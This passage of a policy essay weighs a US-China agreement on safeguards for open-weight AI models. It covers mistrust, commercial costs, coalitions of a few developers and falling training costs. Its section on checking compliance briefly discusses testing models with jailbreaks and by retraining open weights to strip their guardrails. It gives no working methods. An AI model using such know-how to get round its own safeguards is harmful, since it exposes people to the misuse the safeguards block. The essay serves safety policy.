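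### Whether the US and China could agree on a minimum

The best argument that the United States and China could agree on AI safeguards is that criminals and terrorists threaten both countries. Bessent complains that attackers are already using "dangerous" Chinese models, and Beijing has proposed export controls partly to prevent misuse. A standard against helping with biological weapons or attacks on hospitals would not require either government to give up anything it openly wants. The standard could exclude military AI, which would avoid the hardest questions.

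The US and China already cooperate to limit the trade in chemicals used to make fentanyl. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that China recently restricted exports of two more of these chemicals and that the US welcomed the move. China was limiting what its own companies could sell to reduce harm by criminals abroad, and a standard for open weights would involve roughly the same thing. The comparison is imperfect because China can still block future shipments of a chemical after some have been exported, but a single release is enough to make a model available abroad.

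Chinese developers have also made an agreement easier to write. DeepSeek's policy, if the company is applying it, already includes red lines and testing models without guardrails. Negotiators could start from these rules, and because a leading Chinese open-weight developer wrote them for itself, China couldn't easily dismiss them as an American attempt to hold back its companies.

Mistrust is the most obvious obstacle. PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) reports that each country sees the other as the problem. Bessent's answer to dangerous Chinese models is for American companies to keep their lead. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US again tightened its restrictions on advanced chips. Chinese officials may reasonably suspect that a safety standard would become another reason to limit their companies, and American officials may suspect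 that China would sign one and not enforce it.

An agreement could be written to take effect only once every essential party has joined, which would ease each party's fear of being the only one to comply. But this would also let any one of them block the agreement. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, for example, takes effect only after 44 named countries ratify it. It is still not in force because nine of them, including the US and China, have not done so.

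Commercial interest is harder to overcome. Chinese companies depend much more on open weights than Anthropic or OpenAI do, so a rule against releasing dangerous weights would cost them more. The US would probably have to give something in return. Chips are the most valuable thing it could offer, but it is currently reducing China's access to them. A narrow rule covering only a few dangerous skills would cost companies less, because they could remove those skills and still release the rest of the model.

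#### Checking compliance

An agreement on safeguards is easier to verify than many arms agreements, at least after the models are released. Each government can download the other's open-weight models and test them on its own machines. If a standard allowed at most 1% of harmful requests to succeed, a tester who sent about 300 randomly chosen harmful requests and got no harmful answer could be 95% confident that the model met it. The tester would also have to try retraining an open-weight model, since an attacker would.

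By then, however, the weights are public. Checking beforehand means giving testers an unreleased model, and neither country will want to hand its best models to a rival government. Each country could instead test its own companies' models with a method both had approved, or a third country could do the testing. Hosted models would need repeated testing because their filters change, as Grok 4.7's did.

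The two sides would also have to agree on which jailbreaks to use, since the choice strongly affects the results. Developers could train against a fixed, published list without making their models much safer, but if the governments kept the list secret, a company that failed might suspect a political motive. Publishing the jailbreak methods but keeping the test requests secret would be a reasonable compromise.

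### Agreement among a few developers

For a harm that takes a fixed level of skill, an international agreement needs to include only the developers whose models have reached that level. A treaty between the United States and China would not bind Mistral in France or developers in the United Arab Emirates and South Korea, but for such a harm, their absence would matter only if their models had reached that level.

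Suppose again that Alpha, Beta and Gamma have models with capabilities of 90, 80 and 70, and that a harm requires a capability of 85. Only Alpha has to join an agreement today. If every model gains two points a month, Beta has to join within two and a half months and Gamma within seven and a half. An agreement can therefore start small, as long as other developers join before their models can cause the harm.

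An agreement among the leading American companies alone would work for about as long as those companies stay ahead of open-weight models, and their lead in cyber skills is only months. If DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba also joined, the agreement would work until another developer reached the capabilities it was meant to control. That might take considerably longer, because the next developers have less money and fewer chips. An agreement among perhaps eight companies in two countries is much more realistic than a worldwide treaty.

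Falling training costs would eventually end this period. After GPT-3, they fell to a tenth in two years. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $10 million in two years and $1 million in four, which many companies and some criminal groups could afford. Distillation from the leaders' models and better software around weights that are already public could shorten the time further.

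The protection an agreement provides could also end overnight if a thief or a careless employee leaked the weights of one leading model, or if one member decided that its rivals were cheating and released its own weights. Members could reduce these risks by securing their weights and letting outsiders test their models regularly. Governments could make the protection last longer by selling chips only to developers that meet the standard.

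A short agreement could help because some defences are due soon. The new US policy on DNA screening takes full effect in October 2027, about ten months from now. If the few developers whose models could guide a beginner through making a biological weapon all withheld that help until then, the beginner would find fewer careless DNA suppliers by the time a permissive model could give the same help.
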